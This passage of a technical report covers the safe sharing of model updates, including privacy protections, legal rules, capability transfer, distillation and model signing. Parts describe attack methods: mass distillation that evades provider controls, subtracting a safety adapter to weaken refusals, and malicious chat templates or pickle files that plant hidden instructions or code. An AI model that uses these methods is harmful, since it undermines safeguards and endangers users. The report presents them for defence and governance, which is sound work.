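The coordinator adds 62, 28 and 25 to get 115, which is 15 modulo 100. Because the masks cancel, 15 is the sum of the three updates. A's message of 62 reveals nothing about its update, because a different pair of masks could have turned any other value into 62.

If C's connection fails, its masks no longer cancel. So participants split the secrets behind their masks among themselves beforehand, which lets enough of the others, working together, remove C's masks. If C's message was only late, a second, private mask still protects its update.

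The protocol hides each update from the coordinator and from anyone who intercepts the messages. It can't protect C if A and B collude, because they can subtract their own updates from the total (15 − 5 − 2 = 8). In a group of ten, the other nine would have to collude. The combined model is still vulnerable to membership inference and extraction, and the attacker in Guo and colleagues' tests had access only to that model. Hiding individual updates also prevents the coordinator from inspecting them for sabotage.

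The hypothetical consortium's members send their adapters directly to one another, so secure aggregation would help only if they agreed to use a combined adapter instead.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results:

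Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell whether the record was in the training data. The small number δ allows for a slight failure of the guarantee. If δ is zero, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's record was included could raise that estimate to at most 23% when ε is 1, and to at most 99.96% when ε is 10.

Training achieves this in three steps:

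1. Clip each example's gradient to a maximum length. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has length 5, training multiplies it by 0.2.
2. Add random noise, scaled to that limit, to the sum of the clipped gradients.
3. Keep account of the privacy loss. By the simplest method, 1,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each add up to 10, though better accounting usually gives a smaller total.

Every further round of training on the same records adds to the total privacy loss. Differential privacy also protects one record at a time, so a patient with 20 letters in the dataset gets much weaker protection unless the hospital treats all 20 as a single record.

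The privacy guarantee holds even against the coordinator if each hospital adds noise before sending its update, but the hospitals have to trust the coordinator if it adds the noise to the average instead. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which ten hospitals each add noise with about a third of the standard deviation needed in total, and only the noisy sum becomes visible. None of these options stops a recipient from copying the adapter's skill.

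In Ran and colleagues' experiments, differential privacy reduced the AUC of the best membership attacks to between 0.51 and 0.54, little better than guessing. But the model also performed worse on unseen medical questions, with its loss rising from 0.950 without differential privacy to 1.090 at ε = 10, 1.134 at ε = 1 and 1.473 at ε = 0.1. Training took 7 to 31 times as long. Guo and colleagues also found that noise reduced extraction but left the model with a higher training loss.

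Ran and colleagues concluded that differential privacy is impractical for real-world use. That seems too strong for small adapters, because a hospital can probably wait if differential privacy lengthens training from one hour to eleven. The higher loss is a bigger concern, and the hospital would have to test whether it makes the summaries noticeably worse. A weak setting such as ε = 10 stopped the attacks tested almost as well as ε = 0.1, but its formal guarantee does not rule out a far more successful attack.

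### When an update counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. But that December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

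Under the opinion, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board set no numerical threshold, but the relevant evidence it lists includes tests against membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training data.

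The opinion concerns models, but its reasoning should also apply to adapters, because a recipient can add an adapter to the base model to get a complete model. A hospital whose adapter allowed membership inference with an AUC of 0.775 would have difficulty showing that the adapter was anonymous, even if the hospital kept the letters on its own servers.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with direct identifiers replaced by codes may be personal data for the sender but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An adapter's legal status might therefore differ among the nine recipients. But the case was about a duty to inform people, and the court left open how this reasoning applies to model weights sent abroad.

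If the adapter is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict sending it abroad but still governs the hospital's use of the letters for training. If the adapter is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it and must meet the stricter conditions for health data. Sending it outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) also counts as an international transfer. This is simplest when the European Commission has recognised the destination's data protection as adequate. Otherwise the hospital will usually need standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission, and must check that the destination's laws don't undermine them. If the hospital is in a country with three consortium members and the other three countries are outside the area, seven of its nine deliveries would be international transfers.

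Patients may also have a right to have their data erased. If a patient used that right, the hospital would have to notify every recipient, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Recipients can't simply delete one patient's data from an adapter, so they might have to stop using it until the hospital had trained a new one without that patient's letters.

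## Deciding whether a capability may leave the institution or the country

A model update that reveals nothing about any patient can still give its recipient a capability that the maker, or the maker's government, would rather not share. Before releasing the update, an institution has to work out what a recipient could do with that capability outside the agreed project. It also has to ask whether withholding the update would stop the capability from spreading, since someone can train another model on the updated model's answers without having its weights.

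### Moving a skill between models

The recipient of a weight difference can add it to a model that the difference's maker never considered. Researchers call this technique task arithmetic and the difference a task vector. *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) used it to transfer step-by-step reasoning.

They started with two public versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models from Alibaba. Both versions had trained on the same school mathematics problems. One had learned to imitate worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other had gone on to practise with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours its better attempts. Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the first from the second:

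v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Here θ is the complete set of a model's weights. Both versions had seen the same problems, so whatever they had learned about those problems should largely cancel, leaving the effect of the reinforcement learning. The researchers then added v to a third model, the standard version of Qwen2.5 for following instructions:

θ_new = θ_target + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the change, and 1 worked best. With α at 1, if a weight is 0.50 in the GRPO version, 0.47 in the SFT version and 0.61 in the target, the target's weight becomes 0.64. The operation takes seconds and needs no training data.

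The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the vector raised the score of a 1.5-billion-weight model from 45.1% to 47.7% and that of a 7-billion-weight model from 55.3% to 58.9%. Zbeeb and colleagues report a headline gain of 4.9 points for the smaller model, but for that comparison they told only the altered model to think step by step. They ran each test once, on about 1,300 problems, so chance could explain much of the 2.6-point gain. The smaller model improved most on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult puzzles, where its score rose from 6.7% to 16.9%. The vector also made its answers more consistent in format, so part of that gain may have come from answers that were easier to score.

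Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, found a much stronger effect. They used Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia had built on Meta's Llama-3.1-Instruct. They subtracted Llama-3.1-Instruct's weights from Nemotron-Nano's and added the difference to Tulu 3, a separate model that the American research institute AI2 had built on the same original base model. Tulu 3's average score on six hard tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 29.3% to 63.3%. Nemotron-Nano itself scored 69.7%, so simple addition closed 84% of the gap between the two models.

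Horoi and colleagues also tried to improve on simple addition. Two models can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, in which case a task vector from one will alter the wrong units in the other. The researchers therefore rearranged Tulu 3 to resemble Llama-3.1-Instruct before adding the vector. In one type of layer they looked for the reordering P that made the two models' matrices as similar as possible, which in simplified form means minimising

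‖W₁ − P × W₂‖²

The researchers rotated and rescaled matrices in Tulu 3's attention layers in pairs, so that the changes cancelled and the model behaved as before. This raised the average score after transfer to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on how they measured similarity. The improvement is small, and simple addition did better on one of the six tests. For a release decision, it matters more that a recipient who knows nothing about this kind of alignment can get most of the skill through simple addition.

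The method requires the source and target models to have the same architecture and the same way of dividing text into tokens, and they should descend from the same pretrained model. Zbeeb and colleagues don't expect a vector from a Llama model to work reliably in a Qwen model. Alignment hasn't removed this restriction, because all the models Horoi and colleagues used descend from one Llama 3.1 base.

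A consortium built on a popular open-weight model gets little protection from these limits, because thousands of other models may share its base. In the invented consortium, each adapter's product BA is a task vector. Suppose a hospital releases its adapter for summarising discharge letters, and a partner university's spin-off company adds it to a model that reviews insurance claims. Picking out diagnoses and treatments is just as useful there, and nobody at the hospital would know about the reuse. The contract can forbid such uses, but nothing in the adapter file prevents them.

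Recipients can also add several vectors together. One laboratory might share an update that improves a model's knowledge of chemistry, and another might share one that improves its ability to plan experiments. Each update could pass a review on its own, but together they might give a recipient a capability that neither laboratory would have released. A review should therefore consider what an update would add to other descendants of the base model, including those that already have updates from other members.

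### Copying a skill through a model's answers

Distillation needs no weights from the original model. Someone sends prompts to a "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to produce them. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The student can have a completely different architecture, so the compatibility limits on task vectors don't apply. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

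Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a post of 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide examples for training another model to reason.

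The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each customer's use would have caught little. Anthropic says it instead looked for coordination, such as thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts. One reseller's network allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

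The US government later made similar accusations in an April memorandum by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, about campaigns based mainly in China. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities but that their makers could strip out security protections. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's planned response would worry the Chinese laboratories.

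On 8 September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the agencies' allegation that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the agencies accept distillation itself as legitimate but object to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of providers' controls.

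These are all accusations by interested parties, not findings by a court or an independent investigator. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for export controls, and Gizmodo linked the timing of the advisory to upcoming US–China talks. Anthropic's evidence is stronger for the number of accounts and exchanges, which it can count directly from its own records, than for which companies were behind them. For that, it relies on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, none of which it has published in a form that outsiders could check. The agencies have their own sources, but their statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware is a judgement.

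Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This claim matters most for release decisions but has the least public evidence behind it, and Anthropic's post does not measure the effect. The number of exchanges doesn't show how large the effect is. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would amount to 150 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining. But fine-tuning needs far less data. Ran and colleagues used only 8,000 to 10,000 examples to train the adapters in their privacy tests, and a skilled developer could do a lot with 150,000 well-chosen answers.

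Distillation is also possible inside a consortium. If nine institutions each sent 1,000 queries a day to a tenth member's model during ordinary work, together they would collect 150,000 answers in 17 days, and the tenth member would see no unusual traffic. The answers could also pass on traits of the model that nobody intended to share.

### Whether safety work can leave without the capability

Institutions may be more willing to share an improvement if it makes models safer, even with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this case, with the United States and China as their main example. They identify four risks:

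1. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers need to describe in order to study attacks on it.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by putting a backdoor into shared software.

Governments have accepted such risks before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

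Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols the easiest areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. This seldom makes a model more capable, but it carries other risks. An inspector might learn about a data centre's security, and a rival that helps build the checking tool might hide a flaw that lets it cheat. The researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents, mostly contain what both sides already know, and agreeing on them gives neither side access to the other's systems.

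Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder cases. Computers provided for safety experiments can also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluating a model's ability to attack computer networks can require secret knowledge of those networks, while testing whether it makes false or biased statements usually doesn't. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in these areas. Their ranking is a reasoned judgement rather than an experimental result.

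Evaluation also shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and anyone else can use the same methods to make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the simple example of instructing a model to think step by step. In Zbeeb and colleagues' experiment, adding this instruction raised the altered 1.5-billion-weight model's GSM8K score from 47.7% to 50.0%, nearly as large a gain as the task vector had produced. Similarly, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training, can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also improves performance more generally.

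A recipient can also reverse a safety improvement shared as weights, by subtracting the weights instead of adding them. When Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted their reasoning vector from the 1.5-billion-weight model, its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%. They didn't compare this with subtracting a random vector of the same size, so some of the loss may have been general damage to the model. Still, a recipient might subtract an adapter that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, which could weaken any such refusals the recipient's model already had.

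The hypothetical consortium could test for both effects before release. Suppose one of its laboratories has a safety adapter that cuts the model's compliance with harmful requests from 12 in 1,000 to 3. The laboratory should compare the model's scores on sensitive skills, such as finding flaws in software, with and without the adapter, using the same prompts. It should then subtract the adapter and repeat all the tests. If the sensitive scores stay level and subtraction does no more harm than a recipient could do by fine-tuning the public base model, releasing the adapter adds little risk. If either test goes badly, the laboratory could publish its training method instead and let the others apply it. This works best for methods such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of pretraining data, because a description of how to filter is much less useful to an attacker than the text the filter removes.

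### What export law restricts

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of advanced AI models to its export controls for the first time. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. It exempted models whose weights were already public. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

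Even if the rule had survived, it would have had little effect on most shared updates. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. Fine-tuning an adapter takes far fewer. The amount of computation used in training is also a poor measure of what an update can do, since Horoi and colleagues more than doubled Tulu 3's average score without any training of their own.

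Since the withdrawal, the United States has had no general licence requirement for model weights, but other export controls still apply. Some depend on the user or the purpose, such as a military intelligence agency or a weapons programme. Others cover technical information about listed goods, and disclosing that information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. If a laboratory trained an adapter on controlled engineering documents and a recipient could extract passages of them from the adapter, sending it abroad might amount to exporting the documents. A laboratory should therefore check the training data before the weights.

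US export controls generally don't cover information that its owner has published for everyone. A laboratory may therefore face fewer legal obstacles to putting an adapter on a public hub than to sending it privately to one foreign partner, even though publication gives many more people access to it.

The government can also act in individual cases, as it did with the June 2026 directive that briefly cut off access to Fable and Mythos. A consortium that relies on a foreign supplier's hosted model could lose access at similarly short notice. Weights already on its own computers would keep working, whether or not it was still legal to use them.

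China's rules on technology exports are broader in one respect, because they cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as trade and investment, so they can apply to a research consortium. Since 2020 the list of restricted technologies, which need an export licence, has included recommendation algorithms based on personal data and interactive AI interfaces such as speech recognition. A Chinese member would have to check whether its adapter fits a description on the list. The rules haven't generally stopped Chinese language models from leaving the country, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have published their models' weights for anyone to download. The European Union also controls exports of listed technologies and exports for certain military uses.

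Each member of a consortium spread over four countries has to follow its own country's law, and sometimes the law of the country where the model or the technical data came from. The discharge-letter adapter would probably need no export licence in most places, but that is very little evidence that releasing it is wise.

### Sharing the use of a model without its weights

With hosted access, an institution shares the use of a model without giving it away, by running it on its own servers and answering other people's queries. The owner can record queries, limit their number, cut off a user, and correct the model for everyone at once, and users never receive a task vector. But users have to send their data to the owner, which defeats the purpose for hospitals that started sharing updates to avoid moving patient records. Hosted access also leaves the model open to distillation.

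A hardware enclave could solve the data problem. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so in principle even the machine's owner can't read them. The model's owner sends encrypted weights to the hospital and releases the key only after the chip has issued an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The hospital can then use the model on site without sending out letters or seeing the weights. But the hospital has physical control of the machine and can attack it for as long as it likes, and chip makers generally promise much less protection against physical attacks than against software attacks. The enclave also can't stop the hospital from using the model's answers to train another model.

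Protocols that let a provider train its adapter on another party's private data can also leak the adapter. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *VeilTune* that three such protocols let the data owner copy the adapter. In one test, the copy reached 99.2% agreement after a single training step.

Another approach is to split the model among many participants. In Agora, each contributor held one stage of the model, but someone could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) address this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* by making stages from different times incompatible. They work for Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora.

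Their method changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages. Let V be the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. At regular intervals, the participants choose a random invertible matrix T and replace V with V × T and U with T⁻¹ × U. The two changes cancel:

V × T × T⁻¹ × U = V × U

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose V is 3 and U is 4, so their product is 12. If T is 2, V becomes 6 and U becomes 2. If the next T is 5, V becomes 30 and U becomes 0.4. The product is always 12, but an attacker who copied the first stage's V after the first change and the second stage's U after the second change would get 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. In a real model T has millions of entries, and the participants delete it after use.

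Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and found almost no effect on their predictions. They estimated that a change every 30 seconds would slow the larger model's answers by about 3%. They then simulated an attacker who had collected every piece, but at different times, and tried to repair the assembled model by training it. To reach a set level of performance, the attacker needed at least 60% of the computing required to train a model from scratch.

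An attacker could still succeed by collecting all the pieces within a few consecutive intervals. Long and colleagues put the probability at roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is now the number of intervals, p the attacker's share of all machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. Take a model with seven stages and ten copies of each, running for 30 days with a change every 30 seconds. An attacker with 0.1% of the machines would have about two chances in a million. With 1% of the machines, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer offers any assurance. The protection therefore depends on a large network in which no attacker controls more than a tiny share. Long and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest, and they ran their experiments on a single machine rather than over the internet.

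The method makes more sense for a large model than for an adapter. If training a model from scratch costs $100 million, having to spend another $60 million would deter most thieves. An adapter for a public base model might take an hour to train, so if the same 60% applied, an attacker with suitable data would need only about 36 minutes of training.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the model this way also has a safety drawback, because nobody can inspect the complete weights or disable them if the model proves harmful. If the invented consortium adopted the method, its members could still send the model test prompts, but they could no longer run any check that requires the weights.

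## Checking who made an update and whether its files are intact

Recipients of an update can use a digital signature to check that the files they load are the ones the institution released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of freely available software, publishes the format.

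### Signing an adapter

A model usually comes as a folder of files. Suppose the hospital's adapter for discharge letters consists of three: the weights, a configuration file that gives the rank, α and the name of the base model, and a written description. Signing them takes four steps:

1. The signing program computes a digest of each file, for example with a function called SHA-256. This turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
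2. The program lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the hospital holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the adapter files stay as they were.

Anyone who steals the hospital's private key can sign files in its name until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a person or a training system first proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model.

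The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, a list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them without being detected. The log's software computes a digest of each pair of entries, then of each pair of those digests, and so on until one digest remains. A million entries need about 20 levels, so about 20 digests are enough to prove that an entry is in the log. The hospital sends this proof with the adapter, and recipients can check it long after the certificate has expired.

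Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a program that signs and verifies models, requires recipients to name the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it. The program checks the signature and the log proof, then recomputes the digest of every file, and verification fails if any digest differs from the manifest.

A public log shows outsiders which identity signed something and when, but not what the adapter contains. If the hypothetical consortium wanted to hide this information too, it could run a private log, which Sigstore's software supports. Members should then keep their own copies of the top digest, or the operator could rewrite the log without anyone noticing.

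### Swapping a file, the base model or the signer

If an intruder on a server replaces the hospital's weights file, the new file's digest will not match the manifest. If the intruder also edits the manifest, the signature will no longer match it. The check also catches small changes to the configuration file, which can have large effects. For example, raising α from 16 to 64 in a rank-16 adapter changes α/r from 1 to 4, so the adapter acts four times as strongly even though the weights file is unchanged.

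Signing works only if the hospital signs the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, left a model open to attack through unsigned templates and settings. Signing and verifying the whole folder would have prevented the attack, but people who publish on open hubs rarely do so. Recipients should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list.

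Swapping the base model is harder to catch. If a recipient applies the adapter to a different version of the base, all three files still match the manifest and the signature is still valid, because the base model isn't in the folder. The configuration file gives the base model's name, but two sets of weights can share a name. The hospital should include the base model's digests in a signed file, and recipients should compare them with the digests of their own copy.

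Adapters listed for the wrong base model turn up often enough to distort research. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added several public adapters at once to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was listed for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on the earlier Llama 3. The model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by 21.7 points with the faulty adapters included and by 9.2 points without them. The mismatched adapter accounted for essentially all of the difference.

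Aharon and colleagues then checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters, and only six passed. Of those that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base model. Many of these may still work well on the model they were made for, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of public adapters are defective.

Their audit also measured the total size of each adapter's change:

size = √( Σ ‖(α/r) × B × A‖² )

The sum runs over all the matrices that the adapter alters, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Aharon and colleagues required a size above 1. One adapter listed for writing code measured 0.02 and did practically nothing, while the four they accepted measured between 1.1 and 16.6. The base model must still be checked separately, because an adapter made for a different base can pass the size check. Of four adapters considered for version 0.3 of a model from the French company Mistral,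 two were made for earlier versions, and both were large enough to pass.

An attacker can also sign a malicious adapter with their own key or account. That signature is valid, so the check will reject the adapter only if the recipient has required the signature to come from the hospital. The consortium would need a list of its ten members' signing identities and a rule that each identity can sign only that member's adapters, so that one member can't send a file in another's name.

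If someone takes over the hospital's signing account, an adapter they sign will pass every check. The hospital can still discover the theft if it monitors the log for signatures its staff didn't make, but by then the nine recipients may already have installed the adapter. An attacker could also resend an old adapter that the hospital had withdrawn, with its genuine signature. Recipients therefore need a signed version number and a current list of withdrawn versions.

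Signing a model does not protect against changes made beforehand. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them on its own hub, NGC.

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file but not how the model behaves. CoSAI warns that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

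### Compressed and merged copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by a third party. The copy stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Quantization changes the weights file and therefore its digest, so users can't verify the copy with the original publisher's signature.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. An outsider could not recreate the compressed file bit for bit from the information on record for any of the 198 repositories with usable files. None of them recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings, and GGUF has no field for it. The inputs to the compression were available, however, for 148 of them.

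Liu and Tsai were able to reproduce some of the copies. For four of the repositories, they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each table of weights, which the publishers had left out. They then exactly recreated seven of eight files on the x86 processors found in most desktop computers, and five of eight on ARM processors.

The third party could sign the compressed copy, but that would show only who made it. Someone who altered the weights before compressing them could still produce a valid signature. Liu and Tsai also tried to detect tampering statistically, by looking for differences too large to come from ordinary variation between computers. A targeted change evaded this test, so they recommend recreating the file exactly.

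The same problem arises when a member of the invented consortium merges an adapter into the base model and passes on the result. The merged weights are W₀ + (α/r) × B × A, and different computers can round this sum slightly differently. If the members agreed on the software, settings and numerical precision for merging, two of them could perform the merge independently and compare digests. This is harder for a system that assembles its parts while running. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some deployments combine several models, adapters and prompt templates in real time. Each part may have a valid signature even though nobody has signed or tested the combination.

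### Records of origin

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim states something about the model, such as a test score. The hospital could sign a claim that the updated model complies with 12 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If the claim were false, the signature would prove that the hospital had made it. CoSAI's remedy is for recipients to trust that signer less in future, which doesn't help those who have already installed the adapter. Recipients would do better to repeat the test before installation.

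SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used scheme for provenance claims. Its build record lists the system that produced a file, the instructions that system followed and the inputs it used. The first level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and the third also requires the service to prevent the people running a build from forging it. Sigstore's developers have a separate project that generates these records for models built on GitHub or Google's cloud. A hospital that trains on its own machines to keep patient letters in the building can't use such a service in the same way. It would write its own build record, which is weaker evidence. Stronger proof of how the training was done requires other methods.

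C2PA is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, best known for the Content Credentials that some cameras and editing programs attach to pictures. A credential is a signed history of a file and can list earlier files as ingredients, so an adapter's credential could list its base model. CoSAI mentions C2PA as a possible format for a model's manifest but considers it more elaborate than a plain signature requires. C2PA would make most sense for an institution that already uses these credentials for its images or documents.

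Governments have concentrated on a broader inventory. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, much as a food label lists ingredients. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the cyber agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, published the minimum contents of such a list for AI. It divides them into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool, plus the author's signature |
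| System-level properties | The system's components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, digest, lineage, training method and licence |
| Datasets | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity, digest and licence |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
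| Key performance indicators | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The guidelines are voluntary, and the working group acknowledges that a list won't improve security by itself. Organisations have to connect it to tools that search for vulnerabilities and issue warnings. If a base model turned out to be compromised, organisations with a good set of lists could quickly identify every adapter that depends on it.

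The guidelines have a weakness where updates are concerned. A model's own digest has its own field, but its predecessor appears only as part of a general description. An institution can get round this by listing the base model as a second component, with its own digest, and recording that the update derives from it. A complete record for an update would contain:

- its name, version and date, and the version it replaces;
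- the path and digest of every file;
- the digests of the base model's files, including the tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens);
- the form of the update and how to apply it, which for an adapter includes the rank, α, the matrices it changes and the numerical precision;
- who trained it, who signed it and whom to contact about a problem;
- the origin, sensitivity and licence of the training data, with a digest of the dataset;
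- the training method, settings and software versions;
- test results for the model with and without the update, and the digest of each test set;
- permitted uses and recipients, and where to find notices of withdrawal.

The dataset's digest lets the hospital show an inspector later that it has kept the same letters. Nobody can turn the digest back into letters, but someone with an identical copy of the dataset could use the digest to confirm that the hospital had used that dataset.

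### How widely signing is used

OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing program in April 2025. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model published on its NGC hub since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's hub Kaggle has also integrated the signing format. These hubs cover only part of the market, and a signature is useful only if recipients check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which examined how companies load models onto their servers, found that verification at download was still manual. Some software does the check automatically, including a program from Red Hat, a business software company.

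Records of origin are also patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and only 7.1% named their training data. Even these figures overstate how well the models' origins can be verified, since a name is much weaker evidence than a cryptographic digest.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how developers use models that a security scanner has flagged as unsafe. They analysed recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 software projects and found no sign that the code verified a model's origin. This suggests that warnings on the hub reach too few of the people who need them. Other developers may check, since those who use flagged models are probably less careful than average.

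### Files that can do harm whatever the weights do

A model can infect the computer that loads it even if the model's weights are harmless. The oldest risk comes from pickle, a format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and loading the file executes them. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords, for example, and these run before anyone uses the model. A configuration file can create a similar risk by making the loading program download and run extra code from the repository.

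A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. It can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. These instructions can lead the model to give a misleading answer or, if it can run commands, to run an attacker's program. Testing the weights with a clean template would not reveal the inserted instructions.

The safetensors format removes the danger of pickle because it stores only tables of numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that safetensors loaders reject a file unless the listed tables fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program at the end. GGUF loaders ignore whatever follows the weights. But even with safetensors, an attacker can put a backdoor in the weights themselves or tamper with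 the template and configuration, which are in separate files.

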